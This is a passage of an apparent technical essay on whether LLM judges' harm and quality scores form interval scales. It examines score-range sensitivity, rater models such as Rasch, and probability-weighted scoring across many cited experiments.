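Few evaluators would choose the ranges in the last two rows, but many harm judges score from 0 to 1. The judge's mean score was also between 0.5 and 4.4 points lower on the 0 to 1 range than on 0 to 5, for all six benchmarks and for two other benchmarks that cover chat and writing.

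Rounding explains some of the movement. If the judge wrote only whole numbers on both 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, rounding could put the two positions up to 15 points apart, so it could not by itself produce a gap of more than 20. Noise may explain some of the rest. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but they did not report how many scores would have moved on a second run with the same range.

Large shifts were also more common on tasks that call for more discretion. An average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on four benchmarks where answers are right or wrong, such as mathematics problems, compared with 19.9% on four that involve more discretion, such as writing and open-ended chat. Rating harm seems closer to the second group, since there is usually no answer key for how harmful a text is.

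### When the top of the scale moves

The largest failure came from a range that looks harmless, 6.2 to 7.2, on which GPT-5-mini gave more than half of the responses a 7.0. Its most common score on the scale from 0 to 5 was the maximum, which it gave to 78.9%. A 7.0 is close to the top of the new range in absolute terms, but the range is only one unit wide:

$$\frac{7.0-6.2}{7.2-6.2}=0.8$$

Many answers that had scored 100 out of 100 therefore scored 80. On average across the six benchmarks, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points relative to a 0-to-100 scale.

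Moving both ends down by 0.2, to a range from 6.0 to 7.0, almost removed the problem. The judge again gave 7.0 most often, but 7.0 was now the maximum, and only 16.0% of scores moved that far. Awkward decimals do not always cause this problem. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often wrote 2.04 and sometimes 2.0, which converts to 95 points, and 12.1% of scores moved. Scores shift most when the judge favours a number that is near the top of the range but not at it.

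Because most of the answers were good, this experiment mainly shows where the judge places an excellent answer. It shows much less about the middle of the scale. A harm evaluation in which most responses are refusals would have the same imbalance at the other end.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score answers from eight models on six of the ranges, which allows a rough test of whether the relative spacing of the models' scores stays the same. The models kept the same order on every range, on both benchmarks. If all the ranges were interval scales of the same quantity, the ratio between any two gaps in the models' scores should also stay the same. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, we can compare the gap between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o-mini, in the middle of the ranking, with the gap between the top two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B.

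| Range | Middle gap | Top gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0 to 10 | 12.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 0 to 100 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 14.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 14.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The ratio doubles between the first row and the last. This suggests that some ranges squeeze good answers together more than others do, although the top gap is so small that an error of one point would change the ratio substantially. The broader pattern is closer to a straight line. If the eight means on the range from 0.74 to 1.48 are plotted against the means on the scale from 0 to 5, they all lie within about a point of a line through the best and worst models. That line is lower and slightly steeper than it should be, because the best model lost 7.2 points and the worst lost 12.3, which widened the gap between them from 54.1 to 59.2. For this judge, changing the range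 affected the ends of the scale more than the spacing of the averages, but subtracting one model's mean from another's would still give a different answer on each range.

### Describing the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two repairs. One prompt listed every permitted score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. Listing the scores helped somewhat, and describing the ends helped more. On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, these are the shares of scores that moved by more than 10 points from the scale from 0 to 5:

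| Benchmark | Original prompt | Permitted scores listed | Ends described |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

The description nearly solved the problem in mathematics, where a judge can recognise a fully correct answer. It helped much less on Arena-Hard, where someone can nearly always imagine a better reply. Harm has no natural maximum either, so "extremely harmful" may define the top of a scale about as vaguely as "perfect" does for a difficult request.

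*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also recommends showing the judge an answer that deserves full marks. In its experiments, scores changed when researchers only reversed the order of the rubric or relabeled the grades. It suggests using letters or Roman numerals as labels, which may make the judge's choice of grade more stable. But converting those labels back into numbers to average them would again assume that the grades are equally spaced.

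### Stronger judges and other languages

Kim and colleagues compared seventeen judges on two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48, using science and mathematics questions. The average score moved by only 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7-Plus, compared with 56.5 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing a judge by how well it orders answers can mean choosing one with a far less stable scale. Given a right and a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B scored the right one higher 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, with ties counting as half. Yet 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with only 15.7% of Qwen3-8B's.

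Weak judges can fail even when a scale's numbers shift but its width stays the same. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small models rate the coherence of summaries on four five-point scales that differed only by an added constant. Llama-3.1-8B's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.38 on 0 to 4, 0.31 on 1 to 5, 0.26 on 2 to 6 and 0.43 on 3 to 7. Adding a constant to every score cannot change a ranking, so the model was not just shifting the same scores to fit each scale. On the 2 to 6 scale, Llama gave most summaries a 4, while Qwen models tended to give a 2.

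The language of the prompt can make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues translated the judge's instructions and left the Arena-Hard answers in English. On the range from 0.74 to 1.48, 28.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points with English instructions, 31.8% with Japanese, 53.8% with Korean and 63.8% with Chinese. On the range from 0 to 100, the share stayed between 6.6% and 8.6% in all four languages, so using a conventional range avoided most of the effect on this benchmark. On IFEval, however, about a quarter or more of the scores moved by more than 10 points in every language, even on the range from 0 to 100.

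### Toxicity on four scales

Toxicity is closer to harm than answer quality is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate each of 521 short sentences from 1 (not at all toxic) to 7 (very toxic). Ten models then rated the same sentences on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) with prompts of three lengths, for a total of 120 combinations. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted every score to the 1 to 7 range and compared it with the average human rating.

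| Scale | Average size of bias | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Bias here is the difference between a judge's mean and the human mean over all the sentences. It was small, about 2% of the range, except on the scale with negative numbers. Both finer scales did slightly better than the scale from 1 to 7, partly because of rounding. An average of 15 ratings is seldom a whole number, so a judge limited to whole numbers would miss it by roughly 0.25 on average even if its judgment were perfect.

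For one combination of model and prompt, the choice of scale shifted the bias by 0.93 points, or 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size would raise an average of 0.6 above a threshold of 0.7. Without the scale from −3 to 3, the largest shift was 0.29 points (about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the average shift was 0.07 points (about 0.01).

The scales from −3 to 3 and from 1 to 7 both have seven whole numbers, so rounding cannot explain why their scores differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge that gives it 0 has put it halfway up the scale. If this happened to one sentence in ten, the mean would rise by 0.3 points, which is about the rise observed.

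The small average bias does not rule out a compressed scale, because a judge could overrate mild sentences and underrate vicious ones, and these errors could cancel in the mean. The experiment also provides little evidence about the top of the scale, which matters most to safety evaluators, because the researchers removed the most toxic sentences to protect the people rating them.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, which tested five models on sixteen scales. The scales had 3 to 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and were placed around zero or above it. The models rated 5,000 online comments for toxicity, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning. Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by an average of about 0.10 on a range from 0 to 1, and moved about 20% of texts into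 a different third of that range.

Some of that comes from rounding. A whole-number scale with three points allows only 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text that belongs at 0.3 is rounded to 0.5, which puts it in the middle third. Rounding cannot explain the effect of negative numbers, because those comparisons kept the number of points fixed. Toxicity scores changed the most with the scale, especially when it included negative numbers. Unlike sentiment, which runs from bad to good, toxicity runs from none to a lot and has no opposite for negative numbers to describe. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. People apparently took the negative numbers to mean the presence of an opposite quality. Harm also runs from none to a lot, so a harm scale should start at zero or above.

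Jo and colleagues measured how much each text's score changed, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured how much the average score changed. This may explain much of the difference between their results. If half of the scores rise by 0.1 and half fall by 0.1, the average does not change. Changes in individual scores matter when a threshold is applied to single responses, while changes in the average matter more when two chatbots' mean scores are compared.

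### Raising the floor

Dai and Wang, who found that models' confidence scores cluster on round numbers, also raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20, 40 and 60 while keeping the top at 100. The prompt always described the bottom as "no confidence" and the top as "absolute certainty". A model that adjusted its scores correctly to each scale would spread its answers over the same share of every range.

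On the scale from 0 to 100, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered 12.4 points, or 12.4% of the range. On the scale from 60 to 100, they covered less than 3 points, or 7.2% of the range. Rescaling the old answers to fit the new range would have kept the share at 12.4%, and repeating the same numbers would have raised it to 31%, so the model gave more tightly clustered answers than either would have produced. Qwen3-30B's answers on the scale from 60 to 100 covered 3.1% of the range, just over 1 point.

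The models kept favoring familiar numbers even when the range was irregular. On a range from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 76.8% of the time, although a confidence of 95 out of 100 would translate to 69. On a range from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of the answers, depending on the model, were clearly outside the range. An evaluator who changed such answers to 38 without reporting it would be fabricating part of the data.

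### Why the recommendations differ

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, the January 2026 experiment with six judges and three ranges, recommends a scale from 0 to 5 in its title. It measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is shifted or stretched. Across 150 items, the correlation between the average scores of the six judges and those of twelve graduate students was 0.853 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The students changed scale along with the models, so each range had its own human reference scores. The students also agreed with each other least on the scale from 0 to 10, which may partly explain the weaker result there.

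*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* also compared each judge's own scores across the three ranges. The average correlation was 0.95 for ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups used to test for hate speech, but 0.74 for MT-Bench, which contains open-ended conversations. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.97 on ToxiGen and only 0.48 on MT-Bench. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so part of the disagreement is noise. The ToxiGen result is encouraging for harm scores, but if most statements are plainly hateful or plainly innocent, agreement about the two extremes can produce a high correlation even when the scores in between change with the range.

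Other studies favour other ranges because they rated different things and defined success differently.

| Study | What the judges rated | What counted as success | Favoured range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* | Six mixed benchmarks | Agreement with people who used the same range | 0 to 5 |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff | Toxicity and sentiment | Closeness to human ratings from 1 to 7 | 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 |
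| Dai and Wang | Confidence in their own answers | Higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones | 0 to 20 |

Dai and Wang base their preference for a 0 to 20 scale on small differences. GPT-5.2 reached 0.95 on that scale and 0.92 on a 0 to 100 scale, using a measure where 1 means the confidence scores carry all the available information about which answers are right.

None of these criteria tests for equal steps. Separating right answers from wrong ones uses only the order of the confidence scores. Agreement with people comes closer, but if the people's ratings have unequal steps, the judge that agrees with them best will reproduce those steps. The recommendations are useful for getting stable or informative scores, but they cannot identify the range on which a difference of 0.1 always means the same amount of harm.

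### Do good judges with good rubrics pass?

A defender of harm scores could reply that the worst failures come from small models, unusual ranges and bare prompts, and a good deal of evidence supports this. GPT-5.4's scores barely changed on average, even on a range from 0.74 to 1.48. In the toxicity experiment, the longest prompts, which described the points of the scale and gave more scored examples, cut the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 and reduced the effect of the −3 to 3 scale. However, the example scores came from the same human panel, so the prompts showed the judges how that panel used its scale as well as what the numbers meant.

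Jo and colleagues found that rubrics did not make scores less sensitive to the scale. Their rubrics split a concept such as toxicity into several aspects, and the model scored each one before giving a final score. Even the short prompts defined the bottom, middle and top of the scale. The two findings are compatible if explaining the concept helps less than attaching particular numbers to particular texts. Jo and colleagues ran all the models at their lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning could reduce the sensitivity of the open models, so capable judges might do better than the main results suggest.

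The shift also has to be small compared with the differences people report. An average shift of 3.7 points out of 100 is 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far below a gap of 0.05 between two chatbots. If a change of range shifted both chatbots' scores equally, the gap would stay the same, but GPT-5-mini's scores fell more for weak models than for strong ones. So comparing two chatbots on one fixed scale, with one judge and one prompt, is safer than converting scores from studies that used different scales.

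Such conversions are even riskier with the harm rubrics in use, which define their points differently. One judge prompt that Wan and colleagues reproduce uses a scale from 1 to 5, "with 5 being extremely harmful", and describes no other point. *Safe for Whom?* describes all seven points of its severity scale. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of requests that combine text and images, uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which 1 to 3 means minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 means irreversible but not lethal harm, and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic harm.

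Suppose bad medical advice leaves someone permanently blind. In *Safe for Whom?*, permanent disability scores 7, the maximum, which converts to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *MME-Safety*, the same injury counts as irreversible but not lethal, which converts to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even a perfectly consistent judge would have to give the injury very different scores, because the two rubrics put different harms at the top. Describing the ends of a scale makes scores more stable within one rubric, but it doesn't make scores from different rubrics interchangeable.

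### A perfect translator with unequal steps

A judge with unequal steps can pass every test of this kind, as the earlier case of a judge that multiplies its scores by 20 showed. In general, let $h$ be the amount of harm in a text and $g(h)$ the judge's private rating of it, from 0 to 1. A judge that translates perfectly writes the score

$$x = a + (b-a)\,g(h)$$

on a range from $a$ to $b$. Converting $x$ back to a position gives $g(h)$ on every range, whether $g$ is a straight line or a steep curve.

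For example, a judge might rate a harmless text 0, a text that causes a broken leg 0.8, one that causes a death 0.9 and one that causes a hundred deaths 1. Its scores would be 0, 80, 90 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 1, 5.8, 6.4 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores match perfectly after rescaling, but on both scales the step from a broken leg to a death is as large as the step from one death to a hundred. Detailed anchors could make this agreement easier to achieve. If a judge matches the text to one of seven descriptions and then looks up the number, its scores will match on any range, but the size of the steps will have been chosen by whoever wrote the rubric.

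## Statistical models of judges as raters

A statistical model can estimate the size of the steps between a judge's scores instead of taking them from the rubric. Educational testers use such models because examiners differ in strictness, and a student's grade shouldn't depend on who marked the paper. The models treat the labels 1 to 5 only as ordered categories. They assume that each text has an unobserved position on a continuous scale, and that texts further up the scale are more likely to get a high rating. They then use the ratings to estimate the spacing between categories and how readily each rater gives high ratings.

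### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model describes a rater's choice between two neighbouring categories, $k$ and $k-1$:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is the position of the text, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question (how hard it is for any text to get a high rating on it), $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between the two categories. All four are in log-odds units. Raising $\theta$ by one unit multiplies the odds of the higher category by $e$, or about 2.72, wherever the text lies on the scale.

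Suppose judges rate harm as 0 (none), 1 (some) or 2 (severe) on a single question with a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. A text lies at position 1. For judge A, whose severity is 0, the log-odds are 2 for a rating of 1 over 0, and 0 for a rating of 2 over 1. A rating of 1 is therefore about 7.4 times as probable as a 0, and exactly as probable as a 2. Since the probabilities must add up to one, they are about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, and the average rating is about 1.4. For judge B, whose severity is 1, the log-odds drop to 1 and −1, the probabilities become about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the average rating is 1.0. Judged by raw averages, the text would look less harmful when judge B rated it, but in the model the difference comes from the judges' severity, and the text's position is 1 in both cases.

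In the same example, texts at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 get average ratings of 1.00, 1.41, 1.71 and 1.88 from judge A. Equal steps in position produce ever smaller steps in the average as it approaches the maximum. If the model is right, subtracting raw averages therefore understates differences near the ends of the scale.

A higher category should require more harm, so each threshold should be higher than the one before it. Statisticians call thresholds disordered when they don't follow this order. If the two thresholds in the example are swapped, judge A gives a text at position 0 a rating of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The average rating still rises with the text's position, but the most probable rating goes directly from 0 to 2, so a rating of 1 doesn't mark a distinct level of harm. The usual remedy is to merge categories.

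### Nine models and a hate speech scale

The most detailed application to something close to harm is *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), which studies hate speech. It uses an existing collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it dehumanizes a group, calls for violence against it or calls for mass killing. The collection's creators had already used a Rasch model to turn these answers into a scale of hatefulness. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same questions about 5,990 of the comments, and fitted a second scale to the models' answers alone.

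The comments were in nearly the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The questions about respect, insults and attacks also had similar relative spacing on both, but those about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. More consistent raters produce larger distances, because the log-odds unit depends on how random the ratings are. But greater consistency on every question would not explain this pattern, because it would have stretched the mild end of the scale too.

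Part of the gap may arise because the models read the most severe questions literally. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people considered it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. Around 88% of both groups agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models also took it as a call for genocide. People and models seem to have interpreted the most severe questions somewhat differently, and those questions matter most in a safety evaluation.

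The models' thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide had no overall order when all five answer options were kept separate. This would have been hard to detect from the agreement between the models, which was 0.758 for violence and 0.723 for dehumanization, though only 0.547 for genocide, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The problem also affects human ratings, since the collection's creators had reduced the same three questions to two categories to make the human scale work better. A rubric with five levels of harm could have the same defect, and an evaluator who averaged its scores would then be giving separate values to levels that the judge doesn't really distinguish.

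In Sachdeva and Boudol's formula, a more severe rater needs more convincing that a comment is hateful and so gives it lower ratings. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. For example, severity was −0.18 for GPT-5.4, −0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B. The gap of 0.58 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS means that, at each step between categories, the odds of the more hateful answer were about 1.8 times as high for GPT-OSS as for GPT-5.4.

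Changing the prompt could shift a model's severity by as much. Asking the questions one at a time moved MiniMax M2.5 from −0.40 to −1.03. Reversing the order of the questions cut GPT-OSS's odds of choosing the more hateful answer by a factor of 1.84. The effect of question order was statistically significant only for the four models that ranked lowest on an index of general capability. A severity estimate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt and may be wrong for another prompt. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), so replacing an old judge with a better one might lower harm scores even if the texts stayed the same.

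Correlations with human ratings can't detect differences in severity, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli had twelve judges mark student essays. Their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, yet their correlations with human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Severity has its everyday sense here, since a severe marker gives low marks, which are worse for the student.

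Subtracting each judge's average deviation from the human marks on 100 essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about particular essays. The deviation sometimes varied with essay quality. In two of four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays, and in another set they were harsher on weak ones. If harm judges behave like this, a single correction would not work equally well for mild and serious texts.

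### Prompt versions, reliability and anchors

The graded response model gives the probability that a rating reaches category $k$ or higher:

$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\beta_k)}}$$

The thresholds are now $\beta_k$, and $a$ is the discrimination, which determines how sharply the ratings change with the text's position. The Rasch model gives every rater the same discrimination, but this model can let it vary between raters.

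*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to seven judges that rated the quality of summaries, chatbot responses and images. Each judge used four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model gave each sample the same position across all four versions but estimated discrimination and thresholds separately for each version, so differences in those estimates would show that these trivial edits had changed how the judge used its scale. No judge was acceptably consistent on every quality it rated.

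This model is less useful for testing a scale's spacing. It requires the thresholds to rise, so it can't reveal disordered ones. Choi and colleagues also assumed, before seeing any ratings, that the texts' positions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every judge, which fixes the zero and the unit by convention. A judge that treats all the texts as nearly equal can then end up with about the same spread of positions as one that treats them as very different.

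One of their measures, reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated positions that reflects differences between texts and not estimation error. They treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value and take anything less to mean that the model is basically unfit for judging. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that the value also depends on which texts the judge happened to rate. In its simplest form, reliability is

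$$\frac{s_{\text{texts}}^2}{s_{\text{texts}}^2 + s_{\text{error}}^2}$$

where each $s$ is a standard deviation. Suppose a harm judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a mixture of refusals and dangerous answers with a standard deviation of 0.3, its reliability is 0.90. On a set of near-refusals with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same judge has a reliability of 0.50.

Zhu found that a classical reliability coefficient was a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. The coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the answer key, which contained no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed from each other. The judge's errors were more informative. It accepted 10.4% of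 the points that an answer had left out and rejected only 0.1% of those that were there. Measuring these errors requires an answer key, which harm evaluations rarely have. Zhu also suggests varying the wording of the instructions to see how much the verdicts change, which doesn't require a key.

A few texts of known quality can anchor an estimated scale, but only if the judge can recognise their quality. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested this in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. Four judges rated the truthfulness of answers that benchmarks listed as correct or wrong, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the answer key, the correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With the correct answer in the prompt, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30. The statistical model passed its convergence checks, but these show only that the calculation has settled on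 stable estimates, so they could not detect that the judges struggled to tell true answers from false ones.

Guerra and colleagues set the correct anchors at 1.5 and the wrong ones at −1.5, using the ratings made with the key. But the judges rated all the other answers without the key, so the anchors apply to those ratings only if judges use the scale the same way with and without it. An evaluator of harm would also have to find texts whose harmfulness people agree on. Even two good anchors would fix only the zero and the unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer. They can't show that the marks in between are evenly spaced.

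### Where the equal units come from

The main objection to these models is that they assume equal units instead of discovering them. The Rasch formula adds and subtracts its terms, but anyone can rewrite it as a multiplication. Let $h = e^{\theta}$, and define $d$, $s$ and $t_k$ in the same way from the question's difficulty, the rater's severity and the threshold. Then

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \frac{h}{d \times s \times t_k}$$

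Both versions predict the same ratings, so no ratings can be evidence for one over the other. Texts evenly spaced at 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale lie at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the second. The choice of scale can therefore reverse which of two chatbots has the higher mean, as squaring the scores could.

Defenders of the Rasch approach reply that the data can fail to fit either version. Both require that if judge B is one unit more severe than judge A on mild texts, it is also one unit more severe on grave texts. A judge that is lenient about insults and strict about weapons breaks this rule, much as a ranking can fail double cancellation, and no single severity can describe it. Researchers in the Rasch tradition respond to a poor fit by revising the questions or investigating the raters, rather than adding terms to the formula until it fits, so a good fit means more than it would with a flexible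 model.

Language models do fail such tests. When Sachdeva and Boudol placed the nine models on the human scale, 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question and 82 of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group needed a significant correction to the model's general severity. For example, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted. These results are evidence against treating a judge's severity as a single number, and they show that the Rasch defenders are right to call fit a real test.

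Michell's argument about the assumed form of the errors implies that passing the test would not prove that harm comes in amounts. Passing wouldn't even prove that the scale represents the intended construct. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the ratings that 17 small open-weight judges gave 1,600 news summaries on four qualities. The gaps between actual and predicted ratings were about as large as they should be under the model, and the reliability was 0.948. But the resulting estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37 with those from a model fitted to human ratings. The match improved to a rank correlation of 0.69 when they used only the larger judges and the human experts, so poor raters explain much of the disagreement, which could not be seen from the original fit.

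A statistical model can also fit acceptably overall but poorly in one part of the data. The model's average prediction error was above the median for 74.7% of the summaries when the judges rated factual consistency, but for only 34.8% when they rated coherence.

### Judges with too little noise

These models use random variation in ratings to calculate distances, but a language model judge's ratings can vary very little. If a judge gives a text a 1 on every run, the observed odds of a 1 over a 0 are infinite, so that judge's ratings alone can't determine a finite position for the text.

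One of Sunkavalli's essay judges was fully deterministic at temperature 0. Even at a temperature of 0.7, the judges' ratings were more predictable than the Rasch model assumes. A fit statistic ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, when it should be close to 1 and lower values mean too little randomness. Sunkavalli attributes this to dependence between the five sub-scores a judge gives in one reply, since a good general impression of the essay can raise all of them. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Rasch model as a "descriptive projection" and checks every conclusion about severity against plain averages.

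Raising the temperature adds randomness, but it also changes the unit. The software divides each logit by the temperature $T$ before turning it into a probability. If the rating is a single token and the judge writes no reasoning first, then

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \frac{z_k - z_{k-1}}{T}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of the token for category $k$. Halving the temperature doubles every log-odds value, and therefore every distance on the estimated scale. For one judge this is fairly harmless, because all the gaps stretch by the same factor and their relative sizes survive. Two judges at different temperatures no longer share a unit, however, and the Rasch model assumes that they do.

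Researchers can also keep the judges deterministic and get variation from other sources. Cong and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the randomness in their model came from disagreements between judges and between the four qualities. Choi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and relied on the four versions of the prompt. The estimated distances between texts then depend on which judges are on the panel or how the researchers edited the prompt. Suppose five judges nearly always agree that one text is worse than another. Adding a sixth that rates almost at random would make the ratings noisier and move the two unchanged texts closer together on the estimated scale.

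Another option is to use the judge's own probabilities. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links human and LLM ratings through a statistical model with ordered thresholds. It takes the probability of each rating from the judge's token probabilities or estimates it from repeated samples. To avoid zeros, it adds a small constant, such as 0.01, to each probability and rescales them to sum to one. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of predicting human ratings better, but the constant strongly affects the distances between texts. On a yes-or-no question, a text's position is the log-odds the judge gives to "yes". If the judge is certain of "yes", the position is 4.6 with a constant of 0.01 and 6.9 with a constant of 0.001. A text on which the judge is evenly divided stays at 0 either way, so the distance between the two texts depends on the analyst's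 choice of constant. And if the judge is certain that an insult and a bomb recipe are both harmful, they get the same position, however much worse the recipe is.

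## Scores computed from token probabilities

Token probabilities can also give a score directly, without a statistical model of raters. The term "logit-based score" can mean either of two quantities. One is the probability-weighted score, which is an average of the ratings a judge might have written. The other is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a text is harmful.

### Averaging the ratings a judge might have written

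The probability-weighted score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k k\,p(k)}{\sum_k p(k)}$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability of the token for rating $k$ and the sums run over the permitted ratings. Suppose a judge rates harm from 1 to 9 and gives a probability of 0.6 to 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 2. The score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8, while the written answer, if the software takes the most probable token, is 7. The division matters when the judge also gives some probability to tokens that are not ratings, such as the first word of a sentence. If such tokens took a fifth of the probability, the sum without the division would drop to 5.44.

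A judge that assigns a probability of 0.8 to 7 and 0.2 to 6 would also produce 6.8. It splits its probability between neighbouring grades, whereas the first judge assigns a one-in-ten chance to the text being almost harmless. An evaluator who stores only the average can't tell these cases apart.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed the weighting in *G-EVAL* for judges that rate summaries and dialogue. They had noticed that one digit often dominated the ratings, and that models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which caused many ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the team estimated them from 20 sampled answers. The weighting raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514. On a second rank measure, the unweighted scores did better, which Liu and colleagues attributed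 to how that measure handles ties.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the idea much more widely, again on quality, not harm. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small models. Each judge scored two responses separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one, with or without writing an explanation first. A judgment counted as correct if it favoured the response that the benchmark listed as better, and a tie counted as half right. The average of the distribution was more accurate than its most probable value in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored responses separately and without an explanation, using the average raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On RewardBench's safety questions, the part closest to harm,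 the gains were only 1.2 and 2.6 points.

Nearly all of the overall gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the averages picked the right response in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, this adds 3.7 points of the total 4.0-point gain. The same calculation for Llama, with 35% ties and 69% accuracy, gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. The averages therefore contain information about order that the most probable scores lose, but this kind of benchmark can't show whether the gaps between the averages are the right size.

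### Ratings that take more than one token

The formula is simple only if every rating is a single token. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that writes one digit at a time starts both 1 and 10 with the same token, so a program that reads only the first token records a 10 as a 1. Qwen models split 10 this way, which may explain an odd result from Girrbach and colleagues. Weighted scores from Qwen3 14B had an average correlation of only 0.29 with reference ratings of quality, compared with 0.53 for its written scores on a ten-point scale. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has a single token for 10, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.61. Girrbach and colleagues instead attribute Qwen's low correlation to poorly calibrated probabilities.

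Merdjanovska and colleagues offer a workaround for two-digit confidence scores. They average the possible tens digits and the possible units digits separately, then add the results:

$$S = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units}=d)$$

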